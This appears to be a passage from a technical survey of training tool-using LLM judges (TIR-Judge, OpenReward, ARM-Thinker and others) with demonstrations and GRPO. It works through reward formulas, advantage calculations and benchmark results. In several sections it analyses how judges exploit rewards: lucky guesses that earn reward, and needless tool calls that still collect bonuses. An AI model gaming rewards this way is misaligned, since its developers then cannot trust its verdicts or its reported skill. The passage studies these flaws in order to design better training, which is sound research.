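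Two existing sets of demonstrations, in which most trajectories had only one or two calls, gave no better results than starting without any. Accuracy immediately after training on demonstrations was a poor predictor of the final result. On the AIME 2025 competition, the team's 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% at that stage, below the original model's 72.7% without tools, but reinforcement learning then raised its score to 85.0%.

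The best number of calls for a judge is probably much lower, since counting the Os in two letters takes one call. Trajectories with nine or more calls may also come from harder problems, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the experiment suggests that before copying a teacher, a developer should check how often it calls its tools.

Filtering by verdict also lets lucky guesses through. Gemini-2.5-Flash with Python ranked 78.0% of the PPE Correctness pairs correctly. If it could reliably judge 56% of them and guessed on the rest, it would reach that score with 22 lucky guesses in every 100 pairs, so about 28% of the trajectories with correct verdicts would be lucky. Requiring two independent correct verdicts would reduce that share to about 16%.

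Even when the teacher or judge does not guess, its call may have little to do with the question. In another trace that Li and colleagues present as a success, the question is why people still support supply-side economics, but the answer mostly explains what the theory is. Themis searched for a definition, found one that matched the answer almost word for word and gave the answer a high score of 38.81. Its rationale also wrongly attributes to the answer a point about tax cuts and incentives that appears only in the search result.

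Developers have tried several ways to select better demonstrations:

- **Check the link between evidence and answer.** For *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), which trains a medical agent, another language model rated how specific the evidence in each trace was and how well it supported the answer. The team dropped traces with low ratings. The rating model read only text, however, so it could not tell whether the agent had read a medical image correctly.
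- **Start from failures.** *Tool-to-Self* collects questions that the student gets wrong without a tool and right once it sees the tool's output. This makes it much more likely that the call was useful.
- **Show when not to call.** *AgenticOCR* adds 1,500 examples with irrelevant pages to its 5,000 ordinary demonstrations, to discourage needless calls.

Selecting better demonstrations does not solve the problem of unfamiliar tasks. *MATCH* (2026), which presents a method for training models to use tools, cites earlier findings that imitation transfers poorly to new tools and to arguments with an unfamiliar structure. Hu and colleagues also argue against training judges on demonstrations, because imitation ties a judge to fixed trajectories. They trained OpenReward without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning and a label for the better answer in each pair.

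## Reinforcement learning from correct verdicts

With reinforcement learning, a judge can learn to use tools from only a label for the better answer. The judge attempts the same item several times, a program compares each verdict with the label, and training makes the attempts that reached the correct verdict more likely. The label contains no information about tools, so the judge has to infer which calls help from how often a correct verdict follows them.

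TIR-Judge and OpenReward both use forms of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a model for mathematics. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, whereas older methods trained a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go.

### Comparing eight attempts at one item

For each item, the judge writes a group of $G$ trajectories. They differ because the judge picks each token partly at random. In the simplest version, a trajectory earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages:

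$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{d}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the $G$ trajectories in the group, and $d$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the example from the first section, letter A is correct and letter B contains some lower-case text. Suppose the judge evaluates this pair eight times and gives the right verdict three times.

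| Attempt | What the judge did | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counted Os and tested capitals | A | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Counted Os twice and tested capitals | A | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | Called no tool and guessed | A | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Counted Os only | B | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 | Counted Os only | B | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | Called no tool | B | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | Called no tool | B | 0 | −0.77 |
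| 8 | Called no tool | B | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. A right verdict therefore gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77.

If a share $p$ of the group is right, each right verdict gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65. *AgentV-RL* uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages because the formula removes any difference in scale.

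### How the credit reaches each call

GRPO applies a trajectory's advantage to every token the judge wrote, including its reasoning, its code or search queries, and its verdict. The tokens that a tool returned don't count, because developers mask them. For each remaining token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_i\big)$$

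where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote the trajectory. The clip function limits this ratio to a fixed range, so that one batch of attempts can't change the judge too much. TIR-Judge sets $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.3. If a token in a correct trajectory had a probability of 0.50, there is no further gain from raising it above 0.65. In a wrong trajectory, there is no further gain from pushing it below 0.40. A separate penalty keeps the judge close to a reference model, usually the one it started from.

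Spreading the credit evenly gives some tokens credit they don't deserve. In the example, the needless second count in attempt 2 and the lucky guess in attempt 3 get the same +1.29 as the sound check in attempt 1. The code in attempts 4 and 5 counts the Os accurately, but training discourages it because their verdicts were wrong.

Summed over the group, the advantages still favor the right check, testing capitals (+2.58), over calling no tool (−1.03) and counting Os without testing capitals (−1.55). Over thousands of groups, calls that tend to precede correct verdicts become more common. A call that makes no difference to the verdict gets an average push of about zero, so the verdict reward doesn't remove it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) addresses this for general agents rather than judges by adding a reward for each call, based on whether another language model rates the call as necessary.

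Systems also differ in how much weight they give long trajectories. TIR-Judge averages over all the tokens in the group, so a trajectory of 800 tokens has four times the weight of one with 200. AgentV-RL first averages within each trajectory, which gives the two equal weight but makes each token of the longer one count a quarter as much. Trajectories with tool calls are usually longer, so in AgentV-RL each token of a short, lucky guess is reinforced more strongly than each token of a careful check with tools.

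### Groups with nothing to compare

If all the verdicts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The judge learns nothing from the group, although writing the trajectories took as much computing time as usual. If the judge is right with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Judge's accuracy on the item | Chance with 5 attempts | Chance with 8 attempts |
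|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 17.1% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 66.3% |

The problem therefore grows as the judge improves. Xu and colleagues train TIR-Judge with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves these groups out, so each update uses only items with both correct and incorrect attempts. This saves effort but can't help with an item the judge never gets right, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

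### The code loop and verdict rewards in TIR-Judge

During training, TIR-Judge's Python code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted permissions. Each block of code runs as a separate program, so later blocks can't use variables from earlier ones. If a program fails, the judge receives only the last line of the error message, which names the error. The omitted lines trace where the error arose and can take up a lot of space. The judge can then correct its code and try again, but it can make at most three calls in total.

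The correctness reward depends on the judging format:

- **Pointwise.** The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10. The reward is 1 only if the better answer gets the higher score, so a tie earns 0.
- **Pairwise.** The reward is 1 if the judge picks the answer that the label marks as better.
- **Listwise.** The reward is 1 if the judge picks the best answer from the whole list.

A verdict that the software can't read earns 0. Xu and colleagues also reduce the reward for a correct verdict if the code fails or the format is wrong.

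A random guess earns the reward half the time on pairwise items, but only a quarter of the time on listwise items with three wrong answers and a sixth of the time on those with five. Listwise items therefore give a cleaner signal, but they make up only 1,461 of the 26,361 training items. The rest are split evenly between the other two formats.

A pointwise tie earns nothing in training but counts as half right in the benchmark tests, so a model that tied every pair would score 50%. Ties therefore can't be the main reason untrained Qwen3-8B scored 34.0% on IFEval with an interpreter, a possibility raised earlier in the comparison of prompted judges. The model must often have given the worse answer a higher score or failed to produce a usable score.

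### Training without a teacher

Xu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone often gave poor results, because the starting model was not good enough at reasoning with tools. One remedy is to begin with Gemini's demonstrations, as TIR-Judge-Distill does. TIR-Judge-Zero instead makes its own demonstrations in a repeated cycle:

1. **Reinforce.** The original Qwen3 model goes through reinforcement learning on the labelled items.
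2. **Sample.** The resulting judge writes four new trajectories for each item.
3. **Filter.** The developers keep trajectories with a correct verdict, a valid format and code that ran without errors. If several remain for an item, they keep the one with the fewest tool calls, and use length to break ties.
4. **Imitate.** They train the original model on these trajectories.
5. **Reinforce again.** The new model goes through reinforcement learning, and the cycle returns to step 2.

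Xu and colleagues set aside 5% of the items from each task and use them to choose the best version after each cycle.

Step 4 trains the original model on the selected trajectories instead of continuing from the latest judge. The improvements therefore carry over only through those trajectories, which removes some of the odd behaviors that the judge picked up during reinforcement learning. The preference for fewer calls also trains the judge to drop needless ones, which the verdict reward can't do.

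The team ran two full cycles after the initial reinforcement learning. They report a large gain from the first and a smaller one from the second, in a bar chart without exact figures. Sampling and imitation without reinforcement learning brought only a modest improvement. They attribute most of the accuracy to reinforcement learning and say that sampling teaches the judge to call tools cleanly and briefly.

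### Results for TIR-Judge

In pairwise judging on PPE Correctness, an untrained Qwen3-8B with Python averaged 65.7%, and TIR-Judge-Zero, trained from the same model, averaged 75.7%. The table breaks these averages into their five parts and includes RM-R1, the strongest text-only judge of similar size in the comparison.

| Part of the benchmark | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B, Python | RM-R1 7B, no tools | TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
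|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 58.5 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 | 68.8 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4 | 60.8 | 53.0 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 75.7 |

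About two-thirds of the 10-point gain comes from programming and checkable instructions, where running a short program can often determine the verdict. The gain is smallest on advanced science questions, which more often depend on knowledge, and RM-R1 does better on them without using any tool. In pointwise judging, TIR-Judge-Zero's gain over the untrained model with Python is larger, from 56.7% to 70.3%.

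Training without tools would have produced some of this improvement. Xu and colleagues show their comparison with a text-only version only as a chart, so we can't say exactly how much of the 10-point gain came from Python. The training items also include over 3,000 checkable instructions similar to those in IFEval, and practice with them probably explains part of the 20-point gain on that test. On IFBench, which includes requirements that a program can't easily check, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 68.9%. The untrained model scored 52.5% with Python and 61.3% without it.

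Two text-only judges with 32 billion parameters, four times as many as TIR-Judge-Zero, did about as well on PPE Correctness, scoring 75.3% and 75.6%. Both scored 0.2 to 6.4 points higher than TIR-Judge-Zero on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but lower on IFBench. On CodeJudgeBench, a test of judging programs, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 69.3%, between the two larger judges' 65.8% and 76.3%. A Python interpreter can thus make up for a model's smaller size on some tasks, but not in general. You and colleagues likewise found uneven gains when they used three preference benchmarks to compare five judges that carry out checks before giving a verdict.

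The 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 73.4% in listwise judging on RewardBench 2, not far below Claude Opus 4's 76.5%. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on mathematics (84.1% against 74.9%) but much lower on factual accuracy (64.8% against 82.7%), where its only tool, a Python interpreter, couldn't look up facts.

Training also made the judge less sensitive to answer order. When Xu and colleagues swapped the two answers in each RM-Bench pair, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model with Python fell from 77.3% to 71.2%, while TIR-Judge-Zero fell from 83.7% to 81.2%.

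### With or without a teacher

The choice between Zero and Distill depends on the base model. Across six benchmarks in both pointwise and pairwise judging, Zero scored higher than Distill in 10 of 12 comparisons with 4 billion parameters, but in only 4 of 12 with 8 billion.

Zero also had more training. For the larger model, reinforcement learning took 23 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 8.5 hours for Distill. The full process cost about $690 for Zero and $340 for Distill, including Gemini's fees, and the larger Distill model was usually slightly better. A developer who can't send data to an outside company, or who has no stronger model to learn from, may still prefer Zero.

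In pairwise judging on PPE Correctness, the smaller Zero model did slightly better than the larger one. The smaller model started from a later release of Qwen3, so the two differ in more than size.

### Code that runs but checks the wrong thing

Training the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero cut syntax errors from 4.95% to 1.20% and formatting errors from 0.97% to 0.17%. These reductions are too small to explain a 10-point gain in accuracy, so most of the improvement must come from choosing better checks and reasoning better about the results.

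The error rates also leave out some failures. Xu and colleagues report no runtime errors for any of the three 8-billion-parameter models with Python, but elsewhere they mention code that used undefined variables, which normally causes one. A program can also run without errors while testing for the wrong thing. In one published example, the answer had to be a numbered list with each item starting with a capital letter. The items began with asterisks, which mark bold text, and TIR-Judge's search pattern didn't allow for them. The program counted zero list items instead of seven, and the judge gave the answer the lowest possible score, an error it would have avoided by reading the list itself.

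### AgentV-RL: two directions of checking

*AgentV-RL* uses a similar method to train a judge of mathematical solutions. The judge works in one of two roles. As the forward agent, it reads the solution from the problem to the answer and checks whether each step follows from the one before. As the backward agent, it starts from the answer and checks whether the solution meets every condition in the problem. In both roles, it plans its checks, runs Python where needed and ends with a verdict of "true" or "false".

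The main version of *AgentV-RL* starts from Qwen3-4B and is trained first on 15,000 demonstrations, then with GRPO on 50,000 more samples, mixing forward and backward attempts. The reward depends only on the verdict. Like TIR-Judge, *AgentV-RL* drops groups whose verdicts are all right or all wrong.

Its tests measure how well the judge picks the best of many solutions by another model. Choosing from 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the trained judge reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a Qwen3-4B reasoning model without tools. On the easier GSM8K problems, the trained judge reached 93.3%, below the 95.4% of a specialised text-only reward model. A version based on Llama 3 8B scored only 60.6% on MATH500, which suggests the judge still depends heavily on its base model's mathematical ability.

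### OpenReward: learning to search

OpenReward applies the same idea to long factual answers. At each step, Hu and colleagues' judge can search Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature, or stop and choose an answer. Search is harder to learn from verdicts than code in one respect, because a search may return only a loosely relevant passage, while a program that counts letters gives a definite result. The judge then has to decide whether to search again.

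Training makes two passes through the 27,000 pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter version attempts each pair five times per pass, producing about 270,000 trajectories. The model is rewarded for picking the labelled answer and gets a bonus for suitable tool choices only when its verdict is correct.

When Hu and colleagues removed the bonus and rewarded only the verdict, the judge wrote shorter trajectories, avoided searching and became less accurate. So a label for the better answer was not enough for this judge to learn a good calling policy, even though its training pairs depended heavily on facts. One possible reason is that a guess is right half the time without any searching, whereas the clumsy searches made early in training may not succeed much more often.

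Small groups may also make the bonus more important as the judge improves. If a judge is right 91% of the time, all five attempts will be right on more than 60% of the pairs. Every attempt in those groups gets the same verdict reward, so only the tool bonus can separate them.

The trained judge averaged 91.33% on Hu and colleagues' own test sets. This was about 23 points above RM-R1 trained on the same pairs without tools, and 28 points above the best prompted judge with search. A smaller OpenReward based on Qwen3-4B averaged 81.99%, so the method worked with more than one base model.

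These scores probably overstate how well OpenReward would do on ordinary long answers, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. A judge trained on thousands of such pairs has a large advantage over a commercial model that has seen none. The exact figure is also uncertain. In an experiment on the weight of the tool bonus, the paper reports averages of 89.60% and 86.90% on the same test sets, and neither matches 91.33%. These differences are too small to explain OpenReward's lead of more than 20 points over RM-R1, but they make small gaps between versions of OpenReward weak evidence that one version is better.

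### VR-Thinker: choosing which frames to see

When a judge evaluates videos, the evidence it needs may be in frames it hasn't seen. In *VR-Thinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that compares two videos generated by AI from the same prompt. By default it starts with eight evenly spaced frames, although some videos have more than 170. If it can't decide from these, it can request others by number.

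Each frame takes up about 500 tokens, so the judge can't keep every frame it requests. It writes a short summary of the new frames and later discards the frames themselves. If it requests eight frames at a time and keeps only the latest set, the images occupy about 8,000 tokens however many rounds it takes. The judge also gives a provisional verdict and a confidence level after each round.

The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first learns to imitate 1,200 trajectories from GPT-4o, then its own successful trajectories. It is then trained using GRPO with eight attempts per item. Removing the GRPO stage reduced accuracy more than removing either imitation stage.

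Wang and colleagues pay particular attention to lucky verdicts. Like the earlier estimate for answer pairs, theirs assumes that a judge either finds the decisive evidence or guesses. With accuracy $p$ and $N$ possible verdicts, the share $r$ of attempts that are right by luck is then

$$r = \frac{1-p}{N-1}$$

When a judge chooses among three options (first video, second video or tie) and is right 70% of the time, 15% of all attempts earn a reward by luck. For an ordinary pairwise judge with two options and the same accuracy, 30% do, so more than two-fifths of the trajectories that training reinforces would be guesses.

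To reduce this, Wang and colleagues also require separate verdicts on three qualities: how well the video matches the prompt, how good it looks and how natural the motion is. Half of the accuracy reward depends on the overall verdict and half on the share of these three that are right. A judge that gets the overall verdict right but only one of the other three receives 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.67.

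Four verdicts with three options each allow 81 combinations, so the formula gives a lucky share of less than 0.4%. This estimate is too optimistic because the verdicts are not independent. A video that wins overall usually wins on some of the separate qualities too. The reward also gives partial credit, so a judge can benefit from a guess without getting all four verdicts right. The extra labels still helped in practice, as the mixed reward gave better results than either half alone. But they are expensive to collect, and many preference datasets have only an overall label.

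The table compares the trained judge with UnifiedReward-Think, a judge of the same size that reasons in text but can't request frames. Scores are the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, excluding ties. The long videos are the longest 10% in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | UnifiedReward-Think, all videos | VR-Thinker, all videos | UnifiedReward-Think, long videos | VR-Thinker, long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
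| GenAI-Bench | 80.4 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 81.4 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 79.1 | 80.5 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 71.9 | 75.6 | 69.6 | 74.8 |

VR-Thinker's lead is modest overall but larger on long videos, where eight frames are more likely to miss something. The two judges had different training data, so the ability to request frames may not explain the whole lead. When Wang and colleagues replaced the requested frames with random ones from the same videos, accuracy fell clearly, so the judge had learned to ask for useful frames and was not just benefiting from seeing more of them.

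## Rewarding useful calls and penalising wasteful ones

Rewarding only the correct verdict doesn't reliably teach a judge when to use its tools, so developers add reward terms that depend on the tool calls. But the judge may then learn to make whatever calls earn a bonus, whether or not they help it judge.

### OpenReward with three different rewards

Hu and colleagues train OpenReward with a gated tool reward, a bonus that the judge gets only when its verdict is correct. In simplified notation, the reward is

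$$R = v + \lambda\, v\, s$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, $s$ is 1 if the judge chose a suitable tool and 0 otherwise, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, or 1.5 if the judge also chose a suitable tool, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

The judge's instructions are to search research papers for scientific questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones. The paper doesn't define a suitable choice exactly, but it probably means following this rule. If so, the judge could earn the bonus by sending a useless query to the right collection.

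When only the verdict was rewarded, OpenReward avoided searching, even though its instructions encouraged it to search. With an ungated bonus, which it received whether its verdict was right or wrong, it searched too much in both training and testing.

A group of five attempts shows why the ungated bonus had this effect. Suppose the judge gets a hard pair wrong all five times and makes a suitable search in three of the attempts. With an ungated bonus of 0.5, those three earn 0.5 and the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

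$$\frac{0.5 - 0.3}{0.245} \approx +0.82 \qquad \frac{0 - 0.3}{0.245} \approx -1.22$$

Training makes searching more likely, although none of the searches led to a correct verdict. With the gate, all five attempts earn 0, so the group has no effect on training.

A smaller bonus wouldn't solve the problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.01 gives the same advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's training recipe, reports a similar problem with its search agent. In a group of 16, a single attempt that scored 0.1 above the rest got the same advantage, +3.75, as one that scored 1 above the rest. The recipe therefore subtracts the mean but skips the division. The version without the division did better on held-out questions at every check, scoring between 55.8 and 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the version with it. In the example above, skipping the division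 would reduce the advantages from a 0.01 bonus to +0.004 and −0.006.

For the ungated version, Hu and colleagues define the tool score as 0 or 1 but give the total reward a range of −0.5 to 1.5. These are inconsistent, because with a weight of 0.5 the lowest possible total would be 0. The stated range would fit a score of −1 for an unsuitable tool, and the paper's introduction mentions a penalty for irrelevant calls. The example above assumes a score of 0 for making no call, so the exact advantages depend on which scoring they used.

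### Needless calls that still earn the bonus

The gate withholds the bonus from wrong verdicts, but the judge can still earn it with a needless call. Suppose OpenReward gets an easy pair right in all five attempts and searches in three. Those three earn 1.5 and the other two earn 1, so the advantages are again +0.82 and −1.22. Training then favors searching on a pair that the judge can assess by reading alone. Such groups become more common as the judge improves.

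We can work out how much accuracy a judge could lose by calling and still earn more on average. Let $p$ be its accuracy without the call and $q$ its accuracy with it. Calling earns more when

$$q + \lambda > p \ \text{ (ungated)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q(1 + \lambda) > p \ \text{ (gated)}$$

The table applies this to a bonus of 0.5.

| Accuracy without the call | Calling earns more if accuracy stays above (ungated) | Calling earns more if accuracy stays above (gated) |
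|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 70% | 20% | 47% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |

Even with the gate, a judge that is right 90% of the time would earn more reward by making a call that lowered its accuracy to 61%. Hu and colleagues did not see over-searching with the gated reward, perhaps because nearly all their training pairs had to be judged on facts, which left few where a search would be needless. The judge was also instructed to stop after two failed searches.

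In one published example, OpenReward seems to make a needless call while judging answers to a question about how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. It first describes answer A as more detailed, with concrete examples. It then searches Wikipedia, finds material on Slavic influences that it describes as consistent with A, and chooses A for being more detailed. The search would still earn the bonus, even though it seems to have added little to the judge's initial assessment. Confirming that it added little would require running the judge again without the search.

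The team found no statistically significant difference in accuracy when they doubled the bonus weight from 0.5 to 1. A large bonus can still reduce the advantage given to a correct verdict reached without a search. Suppose two of five attempts are right after a suitable search, one is right without searching and two are wrong. The correct attempt without a search gets an advantage of +0.29 at a weight of 0.5 and 0 at a weight of 1. At any higher weight, its advantage is negative, so training discourages it.

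### TIR-Judge's penalties for faulty calls

Xu and colleagues give TIR-Judge no bonus for calling Python. They reduce the reward when it calls Python badly:

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

$R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_t$ is 1 if all the code ran without errors and the judge made no more than three calls. $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when $R_t$ and $R_f$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 when both are 1, and 0.1 otherwise.

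Suppose TIR-Judge attempts a mathematics item eight times, with these results:

| Number of attempts | Verdict | Code | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | No errors | 1 | +1.72 |
| 2 | Right | An error | 0.1 | −0.42 |
| 4 | Wrong | Any | 0 | −0.65 |

The mean reward is 0.275, so training discourages the two attempts with a code error even though their verdicts are right. A single clean success in a group of eight is enough to discourage such attempts, because it raises the mean to at least 0.125. If no attempt is a clean success, but two reach the right verdict with a code error and the other six are wrong, those two each get an advantage of +1.73. The judge can therefore learn from flawed successes until it starts to produce clean ones.

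The penalty may also discourage the judge from repairing its code after an error message. If read literally, the formula gives a repaired check only 0.1, because the first program still failed. *Rufus-Air* uses a milder penalty that lowers the reward in proportion to the share of malformed calls, by at most half. Under that rule, if half the calls in each of the two flawed attempts were malformed, each attempt would receive 0.75 and have an advantage of about +0.70.

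A correct verdict reached without code also seems to earn the full reward, so a lucky guess can earn ten times as much as a sound check that began with a typo. If 5% of attempts with Python contain an error, and errors are equally common in right and wrong attempts, using Python increases the average reward only if it raises a judge's accuracy from 90% to more than 94.2%. Under OpenReward's gated bonus, the same judge would earn more on average by calling a tool even if doing so lowered its accuracy to 61%.

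TIR-Judge still outperformed a text-only version on reasoning tasks, which shows that it learned to use Python effectively. A short program probably improves the verdict often enough to be worth the risk of an error. Xu and colleagues do not compare versions with and without the penalties, so we don't know how much the penalties helped.

TIR-Judge's training drops any group of attempts whose verdicts are all right or all wrong, so the penalties also have no effect in those groups. If all eight verdicts are right but half the attempts contain code errors, the judge learns nothing from those errors.

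### The rule against tools for chat and safety

For safety and general helpfulness items, Xu and colleagues add a condition to the format score so that TIR-Judge gets full credit only if it calls no tools. A correct verdict after a tool call earns 0.1. The rule covers about 19% of the training items.

The rule depends on the type of request, not on whether a check would help. If a request in the helpfulness data asks for a wedding toast of exactly 100 words, for example, running a program that counts the words could correct the verdict but would reduce the judge's reward by 90%. On a mathematics item with an obviously wrong answer, leaving out a needless program doesn't increase the judge's reward, as long as the program would run cleanly.

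At best, then, the rule teaches the judge to recognise types of request. The judge may not need to learn even that, because the paper includes two sets of instructions. One offers the judge Python, and the other doesn't mention tools and asks whether the answer is harmless. Xu and colleagues don't explain when they used the second set. If they used it for all the chat and safety items, the judge didn't have to learn when to call a tool, because the choice of instructions already determined that.

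Such a rule can be a sensible way to save time when a developer knows that a category rarely needs a tool. But a low rate of calls on chat wouldn't be good evidence that the judge can tell when it needs one. A test of that would have to give the judge the same instructions for every item and include some chat requests with requirements that a program could check.

### ARM-Thinker's tools and two-stage reward

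*ARM-Thinker*, released in December 2025 and published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, combines bonuses for trying tools with bonuses for correct verdicts. Its judge has 22 tools. Nineteen check a written requirement, such as a word count or a keyword, and one crops and enlarges part of an image. The other two find pages in a document by search query or page number. The judge makes one call per turn and gives each image a short name, so it can enlarge part of a crop it has made.

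After learning from demonstrations, the judge goes through two stages of GRPO. The training items for these stages include about 20,000 on image details and 4,000 on documents. In the first stage, the reward is

$$R = F + T \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{at least one call}]$$

where $F$ rewards the required format and $T$ rewards trying a tool. The verdict doesn't count at all. This looks like the ungated bonus that made OpenReward search too much, but the judge gets it only once per trajectory. When every attempt in a group has at least one call, the bonus no longer separates them.

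The second stage adds $A$ for a correct verdict and $S$ for a correct verdict with at least one successful call:

$$R = \begin{cases} F + T & \text{if the verdict is wrong and the judge made a call} \\ F + A & \text{if the verdict is right and no call succeeded} \\ F + A + S & \text{if the verdict is right and at least one call succeeded} \end{cases}$$

The formula doesn't cover a wrong verdict reached without a call, which presumably earns only $F$. The table compares this reward with the others, assuming that OpenReward's tool score is either 0 or 1 and that TIR-Judge is working on an item where tools are allowed. A faulty call means a call to an unsuitable tool in OpenReward, a code error in TIR-Judge and a failed call in ARM-Thinker.

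| Attempt | OpenReward, gated | OpenReward, ungated | TIR-Judge | ARM-Thinker, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good call | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | F + A + S |
| Right, no call | 1 | 1 | 1 | F + A |
| Right, faulty call | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | F + A |
| Wrong, good call | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | F + T |
| Wrong, no call | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

*ARM-Thinker*'s second stage therefore gives the success bonus only when the verdict is correct, but it gives the bonus for trying, $T$, either way. When every verdict in a group is wrong, GRPO still favors the attempts that called tools, however small $T$ is.

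The judge's developers describe $S$ as credit for tool use that directly contributes to a correct verdict. But the formula only requires that a call succeeded and the verdict was right, so calls that didn't help can also earn the bonus. In the earlier example about a complaint form, the judge would have earned the same reward if it had retrieved an irrelevant page and guessed the correct zip code, as it would about half the time.

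### What ARM-Thinker gained

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from *ARM-Thinker*, its base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and GPT-4o. VL-RewardBench tests judgments of answers about images, and ARMBench-VL is the *ARM-Thinker* developers' own benchmark.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 50.1 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (text only) | 47.1 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
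| ARMBench-VL, image details | 51.8 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| ARMBench-VL, instructions | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| ARMBench-VL, documents | 41.1 | 52.4 | 58.7 |

Across the three benchmarks, *ARM-Thinker* averages 64.0%, up from 47.8% for its base model and just below GPT-4o's 64.9%. The largest gain, 28 points, is on checking instructions, although the reinforcement learning included no items of that kind. The developers conclude that the judge's skill with tools transferred to new tasks. Some of this gain may simply be due to the roughly 1,000 demonstrations of instruction checking the judge had seen, and to the base model's low starting score, which was below the 50% that guessing would achieve on these true-or-false items.

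*ARM-Thinker*'s document score is much weaker, at 52.4%, even though it was trained with its document tools. Guessing would score about 50%, because each item seems to have only two possible verdicts. The zip code example therefore isn't typical of its performance.

The developers also had the model answer questions about high-resolution images itself. The next table compares its scores with the tools on and off.

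| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | ARM-Thinker, no tools | ARM-Thinker, tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 75.4 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| HRBench 4K | 69.1 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| HRBench 8K | 64.6 | 70.5 | 73.7 |

The model kept 62% to 68% of its improvement on each test when it couldn't call a tool. Training seems to have improved how it reads images in general, and cropping added another 3 to 4 points. The model's average score on six tests of general knowledge, mathematics and logic rose from 44.8% to 49.0%.

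### ARM-Thinker's reward experiment

*ARM-Thinker* tests its reward design by training two other versions of the model. One, rewarded only for format and accuracy, made about 0.7 calls per item and had the lowest accuracy, 77.5%. The other, which also got a fixed bonus for calling a tool, rose to about 1.15 calls per item and reached 78.5% accuracy. The version trained with *ARM-Thinker*'s own reward made about 1.12 calls per item and had the highest accuracy.

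The first result agrees with OpenReward's, since both judges called tools less often without a bonus. *ARM-Thinker* still made a fair number of calls, perhaps because it had first learned from demonstrations.

The evidence that a fixed bonus causes overuse is weaker. The developers describe calling as unchecked under the fixed bonus and disciplined under their own reward, but the difference is about three calls per 100 items. If their reward produces a better judge, the reason is more likely which calls it reinforces than how many. The experiment doesn't show which calls were needed, so it can't settle the question.

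### Search agents respond differently

Search agents offer more evidence on tool bonuses, but they answer questions rather than judge answers, so their results may not hold for judges. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images by searching for text and for similar images. Before training, the base model tried each of the 6,549 questions eight times without tools. The team marked a question as needing search if all eight attempts failed. About 34% of the questions did not need search by this test.

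During training, a correct answer accounts for 70% of the reward and the required format for 10%. The remaining 20% depends on whether the agent's decision to search matches the mark. The team also trained versions with other rewards. The figures here are simple averages over five test sets.

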